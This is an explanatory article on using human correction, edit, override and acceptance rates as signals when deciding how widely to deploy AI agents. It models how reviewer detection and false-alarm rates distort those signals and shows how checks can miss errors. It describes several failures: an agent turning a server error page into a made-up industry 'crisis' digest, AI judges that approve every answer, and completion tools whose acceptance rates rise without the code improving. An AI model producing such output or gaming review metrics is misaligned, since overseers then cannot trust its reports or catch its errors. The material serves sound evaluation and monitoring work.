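# Human correction, edit and override rates as signals for deploying AI agents

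## What is recorded when a person corrects an AI agent, and why does it guide rollouts?

The correction rate of an AI agent is the share of its outputs or actions that a person edits, rejects, undoes, interrupts or takes over. The working definition of an agent in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. People review the work of many agents. For example, a programmer approves a code change before it enters the project, or a support worker reads a drafted reply before it goes to the customer. When the reviewer makes a correction, the software may log it, and the organisation that runs the agent can count the logged corrections. The organisation then uses the rate to help decide whether to give the agent more users, tasks or independence.

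Deployment usually happens through a staged rollout, which releases a system to growing shares of users or tasks, with a check before each step. Engineers call the first small live release a canary. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, pairs the canary with automatic acceptance criteria and with triggers for rolling back, such as a leak alert or an abnormal pattern of tool use. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic to the new version, watching latency, error rates and user feedback for 24–48 hours, and rolling back if quality drops. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a longer sequence for agents, which runs from replay through a sandbox (a closed test environment), a canary and an independent review to wider release.

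Rollout steps can also increase the agent's independence rather than the size of its audience. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a draft standard for logging joint work by people and agents, with three modes. In shadow mode, the software records the agent's output but delivers none of it. In trial mode, output can be delivered, but a person reviews every result. In production mode, the organisation's own policy determines what still gets a review. Their example rule for moving up a mode requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, override and rejection rates below set ceilings, and a human signature. They leave the ceilings blank because the right values depend on the domain.

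In 2026, Anthropic cited a correction rate as part of its case for changing the default mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent had by default asked the user for permission before each action; in "auto mode", an automated classifier checks the actions instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company tested the mode internally, made it the default for individual and team plans in August, and at first kept it optional for enterprise customers. Users had rejected only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic granted that most prompts probably concerned safe commands, but still took the figure as a sign that many people were approving prompts without reviewing them.

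### Failures that set off no alarm

Engineers have long watched new releases for crashes, slow responses and error messages. An agent can do well on all of these and still do the job badly, because a wrong refund or a fluent summary of the wrong document can arrive on time and in the right format. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe this problem at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent. They track latency, token use and the number of tool calls, and find them useful for direction, but say these figures don't show whether the agent did a good job.

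Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, a logging bug stored a web server's error page among the material the agent was due to summarise. The language model turned the error text into an industry analysis of a "crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks kept passing through most of the incidents. A person found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd.

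Wu collected only failures with a silent phase, from a single system, so the study gives no estimate of how common they are among all failures. Still, a 48-hour canary would end long before the slowest of these failures surfaced, and any harm from a bad output may take weeks longer to appear.

People deciding on a rollout need to know the share of outputs that are wrong, but nobody has that number when the decision is made. *READY or Not* (2026) makes the same point formally about the choice between accepting an agent's result and sending it to a person. Whether the result was a success is generally unknown when that choice is made, so the choice has to rest on an observable signal.

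Human corrections are an obvious signal to use when deciding how widely to deploy an agent. They take little extra effort to collect because the reviewer is already reading the output. They arrive within minutes or hours, in time for the next rollout decision, while a complaint or a failed audit might take months. They also come from someone who knows what the task was for. Shahid and colleagues call the moment when a person edits an agent's draft "the most valuable signal in the system", partly because an edit, unlike a rejection, supplies a better version. They also warn against treating these records as ground truth. Reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed, and a low correction rate may reflect a rushed review rather than a good agent.

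### What counts as a correction

The events differ in who acts and at what point in the work.

| Event | Who acts, and when | What the software can log |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | A person, on seeing an output or a request for permission | The decision, and sometimes who or what made it |
| Edit | A person, before using a draft or afterwards | The final version; less often the changes themselves |
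| Reject | A person, before the output takes effect | The decision, sometimes with a reason |
| Undo | A person, soon after the output has taken effect | The return to an earlier state |
| Interrupt | A person, while the agent is still working | An early end to the agent's turn |
| Take over | A person, who stops the agent and finishes the task | The stop; the work that follows may go unlogged |
| Hand off | The agent, a rule or the customer, during a customer's conversation | The transfer to a human worker |
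| Revert | Anyone with authority over the work, after its acceptance and sometimes weeks later | A new change that cancels the earlier one |

Several of these events can be overrides, in which a person replaces the agent's decision with their own. An edit may or may not be one. A support worker who makes a reply warmer leaves the agent's decision in place, while one who changes a refund into a refusal overrides it. Shahid and colleagues point out that both edits produce the same log entry, and they add an optional flag for whether the edit kept the original intent. Frequent changes to tone suggest that the agent reaches the right decision but words it badly. Frequent changes of decision suggest poor judgement, which needs a different fix.

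An agent's log can record an "accept" for an action that no person reviewed. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's logs record an accept-or-reject decision for each tool the agent tries to use, along with the source of the decision. When the source is "config", the software decided by itself, for instance because the user had earlier chosen not to see that prompt again. If a user dismisses the prompt without answering, the log records a reject. An acceptance rate computed from these logs without filtering on the source therefore mixes decisions made by settings with decisions made by people.

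Undo counts can also miss corrections. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that logs every file it creates, changes or deletes, takes a snapshot at each step that modifies files, and restores the earlier state on a single command. Undos are easy to count when people use that command, but if a programmer restores the file with ordinary version-control tools instead, the correction may not be counted.

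People also correct an agent without pressing a button, for example by typing that it changed the wrong file. Somebody has to read these messages to count the corrections, and the rules for labelling them differ. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real coding sessions, sorts pushback into corrections, rejections (including undoing the agent's work) and reports that something is broken. Its corrections include messages that supply missing information. The labelling instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which also draws on recorded coding sessions, exclude information that the agent could not have had, but count questions that cast doubt on the agent's choices. A message such as "the staging server moved last week" could therefore raise the correction rate under *SWE-chat*'s rules but not under *SWE-WhatIf*'s.

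Terms for interventions while an agent is working are also unsettled. Anthropic counts an interruption when a person stops the agent. Cursor counts one when a safety check stops to ask the person, and reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode contain at least one. The two companies' interruption rates therefore measure different things. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, distinguishes more clearly between approval before an action, interruption (a pause or stop), takeover (assuming direct control) and review after the fact.

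### From events to a rate

Every rate needs a numerator (which events count), a denominator (out of what) and a time window (observed for how long).

Suppose an agent shows people 100 outputs. They accept 60, then rewrite 15 of those over the following month. Three different rates correctly describe these results. The acceptance rate, accepted outputs divided by outputs shown, is 60/100 = 60%. The share accepted and kept is (60 − 15)/100 = 45%. Retention, the share of accepted output still in place after a stated time, is 45/60 = 75%.

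The correction rate is harder to calculate because somebody has to classify the other 40 outputs. If people rejected all of them, the rate is (40 + 15)/100 = 55%. If they rejected 20 and never responded to the other 20, it is 35%. Results also depend on how long after acceptance edits are counted. If 5 of the 15 rewrites come on the first day and 10 in the third week, the share accepted and kept is 55% after a day and 45% after a month, even though the agent hasn't changed. Heule and Katz handle this by fixing the intervals in advance. Cursor's "Keep Rate" is the fraction of an agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after set periods. Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*, the logging guide for the Copilot agent in the VS Code editor, lists comparable scores that the software records periodically after acceptance. One measures how similar the surviving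 text is to what the agent wrote, and another records whether the user reverted it.

A correction rate is misleading when its numerator mixes different kinds of events. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) defines a "human intervention rate" as the percentage of trials that need any human action after the initial request, including approvals and clarifications as well as manual corrections. An agent that made no mistakes and properly asked for confirmation in every trial would score 100%.

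The choice of denominator can change a rate by an order of magnitude within one product. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. A pooled rate would depend mostly on how many permission prompts each plan triggers, which is a result of the software's design.

Sometimes the denominator of an acceptance rate is missing. GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) discloses that, until July 2026, usage reports for its Copilot coding assistant always gave the number of suggested lines as 0 for the command-line version. GitHub also stopped counting the same edit twice in newer versions of that tool. A company that tracked the share of suggested lines its programmers accepted could have seen that rate shift that month even though no programmer had changed their habits.

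### Five outcomes, and which of them is healthy

Counting corrections alone also leaves out the work that nobody corrected, and that work is of several kinds. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, a proposal for measuring how organisations take up AI, suggests recording one of five outcomes for each piece of work an agent starts:

- the agent completed it without review;
- a person reviewed and accepted it;
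- a person overrode it, preferring their own answer;
- the agent escalated it to a person by design;
- someone abandoned it partway.

Whether an outcome is a good sign depends on what the designers intended. In a system built for human review, such as an agent that drafts contracts for a lawyer, the desired outcome is "reviewed and accepted", and a rise in unreviewed completions may mean that people have started to skip the review. In a system built for autonomy, such as one that sorts incoming mail overnight, tasks are meant to finish unreviewed, and constant review suggests that the delegation has not worked. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) compares the escalation rate, the share of actions that go to a human for approval, with a target band rather than trying to minimise it, because the best level depends on the organisation's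 policy and the threats it faces.

Young describes cases in which ordinary usage figures would be misleading. A team may use an agent constantly, receive good output and override nearly all of it, so usage looks healthy even though the agent has not taken over any work. Another team's agent may escalate every non-trivial task because it has too few permissions, which looks like shallow use. Young has specified the scheme but not implemented it, and found no published base rates to calibrate it with. The nearest figures come from medicine, where clinicians override about 90% of alerts from decision-support software, with a range of 49% to 96% across studies, though dismissing a pop-up warning is rather different from reversing delegated work.

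The most common correction of a draft, a light edit before sending, also doesn't clearly fit any of the five outcomes. It could count as an acceptance or an override, and without something like the intent flag from CHAP, whoever writes the query has to decide which.

In practice, many systems cannot detect overrides. Young notes that to do so, the software has to link a later human action to an earlier agent output, and production systems often do not record that link. Suppose a support worker copies the agent's draft into an email program and rewrites half of it there. The agent's log records the delivered draft and the email program stores the sent message, but no shared identifier connects them.

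Several ordinary design choices produce this gap. Teams often save only the final text of an edited document, as Shahid and colleagues observe, so the agent's version is lost. For privacy, Microsoft's logs for VS Code leave out prompts, responses and tool arguments by default, unless an administrator turns on content capture. Identifiers also often don't carry over from one product to another. In Claude Code, a single identifier links a permission decision to the result of the same action, but Anthropic warns that any release can break the matching of log events to the saved session transcript. When other companies build agents on its models, Anthropic cannot reliably group separate requests into one session or see whether a person later reviews the result.

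CHAP gives the draft and its edited version the same logical identifier so that a later query can find the pair. Similarly, with detailed logging on, recent versions of Claude Code record the identifier of each commit (a saved set of code changes) that the agent makes, so an analyst can match it with a later revert. Both methods cover only what people visibly do. Shahid and colleagues say their protocol cannot defend against a person who approves an output without reading it.

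## What does a correction rate reveal about an agent's error rate?

A reviewer who approves everything unread brings the correction rate down, and so does an agent that makes fewer mistakes. A small model separates the two effects. It treats every output as either wrong or sound, and every review as ending in either a correction or an acceptance. Three quantities then determine the correction rate, c:

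- e, the error rate, is the share of outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices;
- d, the detection rate, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct;
- f, the needless correction rate, is the share of sound outputs that reviewers correct anyway.

Take 1,000 tasks with e = 10%, d = 80% and f = 2%. The agent gets 100 tasks wrong, and reviewers correct 80 of those. They also correct 18 of the 900 sound outputs, perhaps because they misread the request or prefer another wording. That makes 98 corrections, or 9.8%. In general:

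c = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Escaped errors are wrong outputs that pass review and reach customers. They make up e(1 − d) of all tasks, which here is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, and c does not include them.

A correction rate alone can't determine an agent's error rate, because it also depends on what share of errors reviewers catch and how often they change correct work. If reviewers never change correct work, a correction rate of 4% could come from an agent that is wrong 4% of the time and reviewers who catch every error, or from an agent that is wrong 40% of the time and reviewers who catch one error in ten. If they do change correct work, the same rate could come from an agent that makes no errors and reviewers who rewrite one draft in 25. Logging more tasks makes the estimate of the correction rate more precise but doesn't distinguish between these cases.

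### Three cases

| Case | e | d | f | c | Escaped errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewers | 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 2 |
| Tired reviewers | 10% | 30% | 1% | 3.9% | 7 |
| Better agent | 3% | 80% | 2% | 4.3% | 0.6 |

Suppose a company gives its agent more independence once the correction rate drops below 5%. The case with tired reviewers (3.9%) and the case with the better agent (4.3%) both meet that rule, but nearly twelve times as many errors escape in the first case. A team would need about 32,000 tasks from each case to distinguish the two rates reliably (at 5% significance and 80% power), and ranking the cases by correction rate would still favor the one with more escaped errors.

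Young notes that studies of organisations pair the override rate with override accuracy, which in this model is the share of corrections that were needed, e·d/c. Override accuracy is 77% for the tired reviewers and 55% for the better agent, so it also makes the wrong case look better. A better agent leaves fewer errors to catch, so needless corrections make up a larger share of all corrections.

### How strongly corrections respond to errors

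The equation for c can also take this form:

c = f + e(d − f)

Each extra percentage point of errors therefore adds only d − f points to the correction rate, which is 0.78 points with the alert reviewers and 0.29 with the tired ones. If the agent's error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the tired reviewers' correction rate would rise from 3.9% to 6.8%.

A high detection rate is not enough to make the correction rate informative about the agent's errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker with no limit on false alarms can detect every error by rejecting everything. For that reviewer, d, f and c are all 100% whatever the agent does. All three are zero for a reviewer who approves everything without examining it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same blanket approval in AI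 models that grade other models' answers, where a judge that marks every answer correct reports 100% accuracy regardless of the truth.

The close match between c = 9.8% and e = 10% for the alert reviewers is mostly luck. Lee and colleagues show that the raw score is too high on one side of a threshold and too low on the other. Here, the threshold is e = f/(f + 1 − d), and c overstates e below it and understates e above it. For the alert reviewers, e is close to the threshold of 9.1%, where needless corrections and missed errors cancel out.

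*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured detection and false alarms in the same people. Twelve experts with teaching experience reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had replaced some scores with errors of at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these planted errors were usable. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, so d − f was 34 points. With such reviewers, an agent with a 5% error rate would have a correction rate of 11.7%, and an agent with a 10% error rate would have a correction rate of 13.4%. In the second case, about two thirds of the corrections would be to work that was already correct.

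Reviewers also don't always act on the errors they notice. The same experts could revise their own scores after seeing the AI's, and did so in 21% of ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Software that logged only those revisions would have recorded a difference of four percentage points instead of 34.

### Working back from corrections to errors

Anyone who knows d and f can solve the equation for the error rate:

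e = (c − f)/(d − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the formula for adjusting it. In agent review, a correction corresponds to a positive test and a wrong output to a case of the disease. The detection rate is the test's sensitivity, and 1 − f is its specificity. Researchers now use the same formula for AI judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for a failure rate in the same form as above.

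For the tired reviewers, the formula gives an error rate of (3.9 − 1)/(30 − 1) = 10%, and for the better agent it gives (4.34 − 2)/(80 − 2) = 3%. Both results are right only because the values of d and f are accurate. If a team measured d = 80% and f = 2% while its reviewers were alert and kept using those values after they tired, it would estimate an error rate of 2.4% from the 3.9% correction rate, about a quarter of the true 10%.

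A medical example shows how much a corrected rate depends on the measured sensitivity and specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, describes a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's measured sensitivity (94.1%) and specificity (96.9%) lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

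A good agent creates the same difficulty. Most of its outputs are sound, so a small error in the assumed f distorts the estimate more than a large error in the assumed d. For the better agent, whose true error rate is 3%, assuming f = 1% instead of 2% raises the estimate to 4.2%, and assuming f = 3% lowers it to 1.7%. Varying the assumed detection rate d from 70% to 90% only moves the estimate from 3.4% to 2.7%. Assuming f = 5% gives an estimate of −0.9%. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible estimate means the assumed rates could not have produced the observed correction rate.

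When d equals f, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. The formula also gives no useful answer when reviewers correct nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automated gate meant to stop bad releases. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With c = 0, the formula gives zero or a negative number for any d above f, and no values of d and f recover the 23 defects.

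In a larger set of 220 conversations from the same agent, an AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125. The gate reacted only to missing responses and hard-coded checks, so none of the 125 was recorded as a failure. Human reviewers can also notice a problem without recording it, for example when a support worker mentions a bad draft to a colleague but clicks "accept" because rejecting it takes longer.

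### How much a clean record proves

Even a perfect reviewer sees only a sample of the agent's work. If the long-run correction rate is c, the chance of seeing no corrections in n independent tasks is (1 − c)^n, which is 5% when c ≈ 3/n. So after 300 tasks without a correction, a team can say with 95% confidence that the correction rate is at most about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report operations without complications, and credited it to Hanley.

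The bound on errors is looser. If d = 30% and f = 0, then e = c/d, and the error rate could still be as high as about 3.3% despite the same clean record. With d = 10% the limit is 10%, and if reviewers rubber-stamp everything there is no limit. Setting f to zero is the cautious choice because any higher value would lower the limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical trials, recommends asking, whenever a trial reports no harm, how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long.

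Sampling error also grows when the correction rate isn't zero. A rate of 4% measured on 300 tasks has a margin of about ±2.2 points. Dividing that by d − f gives the margin for the error rate, which is ±2.8 points with the alert reviewers and ±7.6 with the tired ones. The tired reviewers would have to process about seven times as many tasks to reach the same precision.

Those margins assume exact values of d and f. In practice a team has to estimate both from outputs it has separately checked for correctness, which adds uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Narrowing the confidence interval to under 10 points takes about 200 human-labelled examples, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

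### Outcomes that nobody records

A team can't calculate d and f from ordinary review logs alone. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the general problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge grants bail, so the known outcomes come from a group that judges have already selected. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered the problem while consulting for a small-loans company. The company knew whether the applicants its loan officers approved had repaid, but it couldn't know whether those they rejected would have.

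In agent review, outcome data is often missing for both corrected and accepted outputs. When a reviewer corrects an output, the original never takes effect, so nobody finds out whether it would have been fine, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Accepted outputs do take effect, but usually nobody later records whether they were right.

Counting only known errors makes reviewers look better than they are. In 1,000 tasks, the tired reviewers catch 30 errors and miss 70. Suppose customers complain about 10 of the 70. The team then knows about 40 errors and calculates a detection rate of 30/40, or 75%, when the true rate is 30%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983 on diagnostic tests, where the bias arises because only some patients get the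 definitive test.

Checking a random sample of accepted work fills the more important gap. It estimates the escaped errors directly and bounds e even when d and f are unknown. The agent's wrong outputs are the escaped errors plus the corrections that were needed, which could be anywhere from none to all of the corrections. So e lies between the escape rate and the escape rate plus c. Ignoring sampling error, e is between 7% and 10.9% for the agent with tired reviewers and between 0.6% and 4.9% for the better agent. These ranges don't overlap, although the correction rates are almost the same.

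This argument is a simple version of one in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024), which sets limits on how well an AI system would have decided alone, using cases in which people made the final decision. D'Amour explains that, with a single group of human decisions, the uncertainty depends on how often the person refused something the AI would have approved. For an agent, those cases are the corrected tasks.

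### Comparing two versions fairly

A correction rate is more informative as a comparison. If reviewers treat versions A and B alike, so that the same d and f apply to both, the difference between the two rates is:

c(A) − c(B) = (e(A) − e(B))·(d − f)

A team can then learn which version makes fewer errors without knowing d or f, as long as d is larger than f. With the tired reviewers, versions that are wrong 10% and 6% of the time would have correction rates of 3.9% and 2.7%. The correction rates rank the two versions correctly, but they differ by only 1.2 percentage points, while the error rates differ by four.

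Both versions have to run at the same time to keep d and f equal. A before-and-after comparison mixes changes in the agent with changes in the reviewers, who may have become busier or more used to the tool. Assigning tasks at random prevents one version from getting the easier work. Randomising individual tasks rather than whole teams also helps, since each reviewer then sees both versions and brings the same attention to each.

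Reviewers should not know which version they are reviewing either. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how expectations affect checking in 540 sessions where an AI reviewer checked AI drafts. The researchers set the error rate and told the reviewer what it was, and the reviewer checked more when the stated rate was higher. The experiment did not test people, but if people react similarly, labelling a version "experimental" would raise its correction rate even if its work were no worse.

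Blinding cannot help if one version's mistakes are harder to see. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two AI judges scored it about 12 points lower than Qwen because both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Gemma's. For one judge, the equivalent of d − f was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

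Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with one shared set of rates made the comparison worse, with Gemma 33 and 22 points behind under the two judges. With separate rates for each model, the formula gave intervals too wide to be useful. These judges were AI systems, but the same algebra applies to people. If a new version writes more fluently and its errors become harder to spot, its correction rate can fall while its error rate rises. A team that suspects this has to measure d and f for each version. When d − f is close to zero, the team may need to rely on the directly checked sample instead.

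Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can identify the difference in performance between two systems in which a person makes the final decision, even when some outcomes are unobserved, but can only put bounds on how well the AI system performs alone. A trial of two reviewed versions can therefore show which one works better under review, but it doesn't settle how well either would work without review, which many teams planning a rollout also want to know.

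### Where the model is too simple

The equation for c holds on average even when errors cluster, but the rule of three does not. Suppose the 300 clean tasks came from 10 customers, 30 each, and the agent tends to get all of a customer's tasks right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it understands that customer's contract. The team then has closer to 10 observations than 300. With 10 clean observations, the 95% limit on the correction rate is about 26% instead of 1%. *READY or Not* requires the statistics to account for such groupings, for example by treating each patient or customer as the unit of analysis.

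The model also assumes that every error has the same weight and the same chance of detection. In the study by Dong and colleagues, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. So d, the average detection rate, depends on the mix of errors. If half of an agent's errors are two points off and half are four points off, d is 42%. If a new version removes all the four-point errors, the error rate falls by half, but the number of errors caught falls by about 65%. The correction rate therefore overstates the improvement, and the remaining errors are the ones reviewers miss most often.

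A correction rate that counts a clumsy greeting and a missed allergy as one error each does not show how serious the errors are. Errors that are easy to spot are not always the ones that matter. The AI judge in Zhang and colleagues' study had the same weakness. In one test conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy just before confirming an order, and the agent had to check the allergy against the cart to handle the order safely. The judge had no category for allergies and filed such cases under "brand voice", along with problems of tone. *READY or Not* allows a separate limit on severe failures so that minor errors don't obscure them.

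Finally, the model assumes that an output is either right or wrong and that a correction fixes it. Experts often disagree about whether an output is right. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged whether 40 data analyses by AI agents contained a major methodological error. Three reviewers judged each analysis, without knowing that an AI had produced it. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On work like this, the correction rate may change only because the reviewers changed.

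Corrections can also be wrong. If the alert reviewers replaced a quarter of the errors they caught with new mistakes, wrong results would reach customers in 4 tasks per 100 instead of 2, with no change in c. Reviewers can also all miss the same error. All 12 experts in the *EduPanel* study accepted a video's claim that DNA replication happens in the first phase of meiosis, when it happens earlier. The AI system had correctly flagged the mistake. If an expert had overridden the flag, the log would have counted the resulting error as a correction.

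People who check accepted work afterwards also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label 80 conversations independently. The annotators disagreed on eight, and in seven of those, one had found a real defect that the other missed. An escape rate based on a single checker is therefore likely to be too low.

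## What do acceptance and edit rates measure for suggestions and drafts?

A code completion tool predicts what a programmer is about to write and shows the prediction as grey text at the cursor. Pressing a key such as Tab accepts it. In GitHub's Copilot, a programmer who simply keeps typing has rejected it, as Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) explain in *When to Show a Suggestion?*

A rejection of this kind is weak evidence that the code was wrong. The programmer may have been thinking about something else or wanted a different but equally good line. In earlier work, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been doing when each one appeared. A model that predicted acceptance from the logs alone was right 62% of the time, and adding the labels raised that to 84%. So acceptance depends a good deal on what the programmer is doing at that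 moment. In the error model, the needless correction rate f is high for code completion, so a low acceptance rate doesn't imply a high error rate.

### Acceptance and perceived productivity

For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub examined which Copilot usage figures matched programmers' own ratings of their productivity. In early 2022, when Copilot was still a free technical preview, they emailed a survey to 17,420 users and linked 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage data, though the paper's introduction gives 2,631 responses. Respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers into one productivity score.

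Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the productivity score of all the usage measures, but at 0.24 it was still weak. Differences in acceptance rate account for about 6% of the variation in how productive people said they were.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether accepted code persisted, reasoning that a programmer who accepts a bad suggestion and later deletes it has wasted time twice. They checked accepted code after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes, and recorded whether it was unchanged or mostly unchanged. Every persistence measure correlated less strongly with the productivity score than acceptance did, and the correlation generally weakened over longer periods. They suggest that programmers soon see accepted code as part of the file and no longer connect later changes with Copilot.

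Researchers in one study concluded that the acceptance rate is good enough for coarse monitoring of a code completion tool. But the rate tracked perceived productivity, and the researchers did not check whether the accepted code worked. If a programmer accepts a date function that fails in leap years and doesn't notice the bug, the acceptance rate goes up and the programmer may well report a productive week. Both measures depend on what the programmer notices, so they could agree even if the accepted code were full of hidden bugs.

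Programmers also accept code they know is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues cite a survey about translating code between programming languages, in which developers tolerated faulty suggestions and sometimes valued them, presumably as a starting point. An accepted suggestion may therefore contain an error that the programmer missed, or one they saw and planned to fix.

### Fewer suggestions, higher rate

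A completion tool can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a new version of Cursor's completion model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28% higher accept rate. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and people accepted 300. The new one would show 790. If the 28% is a relative increase, people would accept 38.4% of those, or 303, which is almost the same number as before.

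This can still be an improvement, even though it isn't evidence that the accepted code got better. In the example, programmers have 213 fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss, and Cursor's stated aim was to reduce distraction.

Jackson and colleagues explain the training method with a simplified example. The model gets a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Changing the rewards moves that threshold, and a higher threshold gives a higher acceptance rate even if the model's knowledge of code stays the same.

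Mozannar and colleagues show how far the rate can move with no change to the underlying model at all. They used records from 535 programmers at Microsoft to build a filter that hides suggestions people are likely to reject, then calculated what it would have done to past sessions. In their test data, programmers accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 529 of the 1,000, of which programmers had rejected 483 and accepted 46. That leaves 179 accepted out of 471, or 38%. The acceptance rate goes from 22.5% to 38%, yet programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they had used. (The paper gives 45.6% for the new rate and calls it a probable overestimate. The formula behind it deducts the lost acceptances as a share of accepted suggestions, when they are a share of all suggestions shown.)

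A denominator that the tool can't change avoids this problem. Ziegler and colleagues counted "opportunities", the moments that the code editor identified as possibly suitable for a completion, whether or not one appeared. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, accepted suggestions per opportunity would rise by about 1% in the Cursor example and fall by 20% with the filter.

### Counting the text that stays

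Acceptance rates also depend on how much code each suggestion contains. Suppose a tool can predict ten lines, and each line independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants. If the tool offered only the first line, the programmer would accept it 90% of the time. All ten lines would be right only 35% of the time, so the tool gets a much higher acceptance rate by offering one line, even though ten correct lines would save more work.

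Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias. They trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to score shortened versions of correct solutions to 164 programming problems. When the prompt already contained some code, the highest-scoring version was no more than a fifth of the full solution for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, meaning a word or part of one. The researchers note that Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, which would have affected the training data.

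According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that people accept and keep. Suppose one tool offers 20 characters at a time and people accept half of its suggestions, while another offers 200 characters and people accept a fifth. The first has the higher acceptance rate, but the second contributes an average of 40 characters per suggestion shown, compared with 10 for the first. Even if people later delete half of the text they accepted from the second tool, it still contributes twice as much as the first.

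GitHub reported 20% more accepted-and-retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new completion model in 2025. Latency also fell by 35%, which may explain part of the increase, since late suggestions are easier to ignore. GitHub doesn't give the counts behind these figures or say how long text must stay in the code to count as retained, so other companies can't compare their figures with these.

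A character count favours long suggestions, the opposite bias from an acceptance rate. An early version of GitHub's training produced overlong completions with too many comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Retained text isn't necessarily correct either, since code can stay in a file for months because nobody has looked at it again.

### Who is accepting

Some people accept far more suggestions than others. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 interactions with a completion tool inside a large technology company. Developers and projects with a record of frequent acceptance were more likely to accept the next suggestion. The researchers' model, which predicted each decision before the suggestion appeared, was right 92% of the time on a balanced test set. Its most important inputs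 included the developer's past acceptance ratio and the version of the code editor, neither of which describes the suggested code.

Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor, although the company told the researchers that newer versions generally came with newer AI models. The newer models may have been worse, or they may have made suggestions more often. People who put off updates may also accept more of the suggestions they see. A team that saw only its acceptance rate fall after an upgrade couldn't tell these explanations apart.

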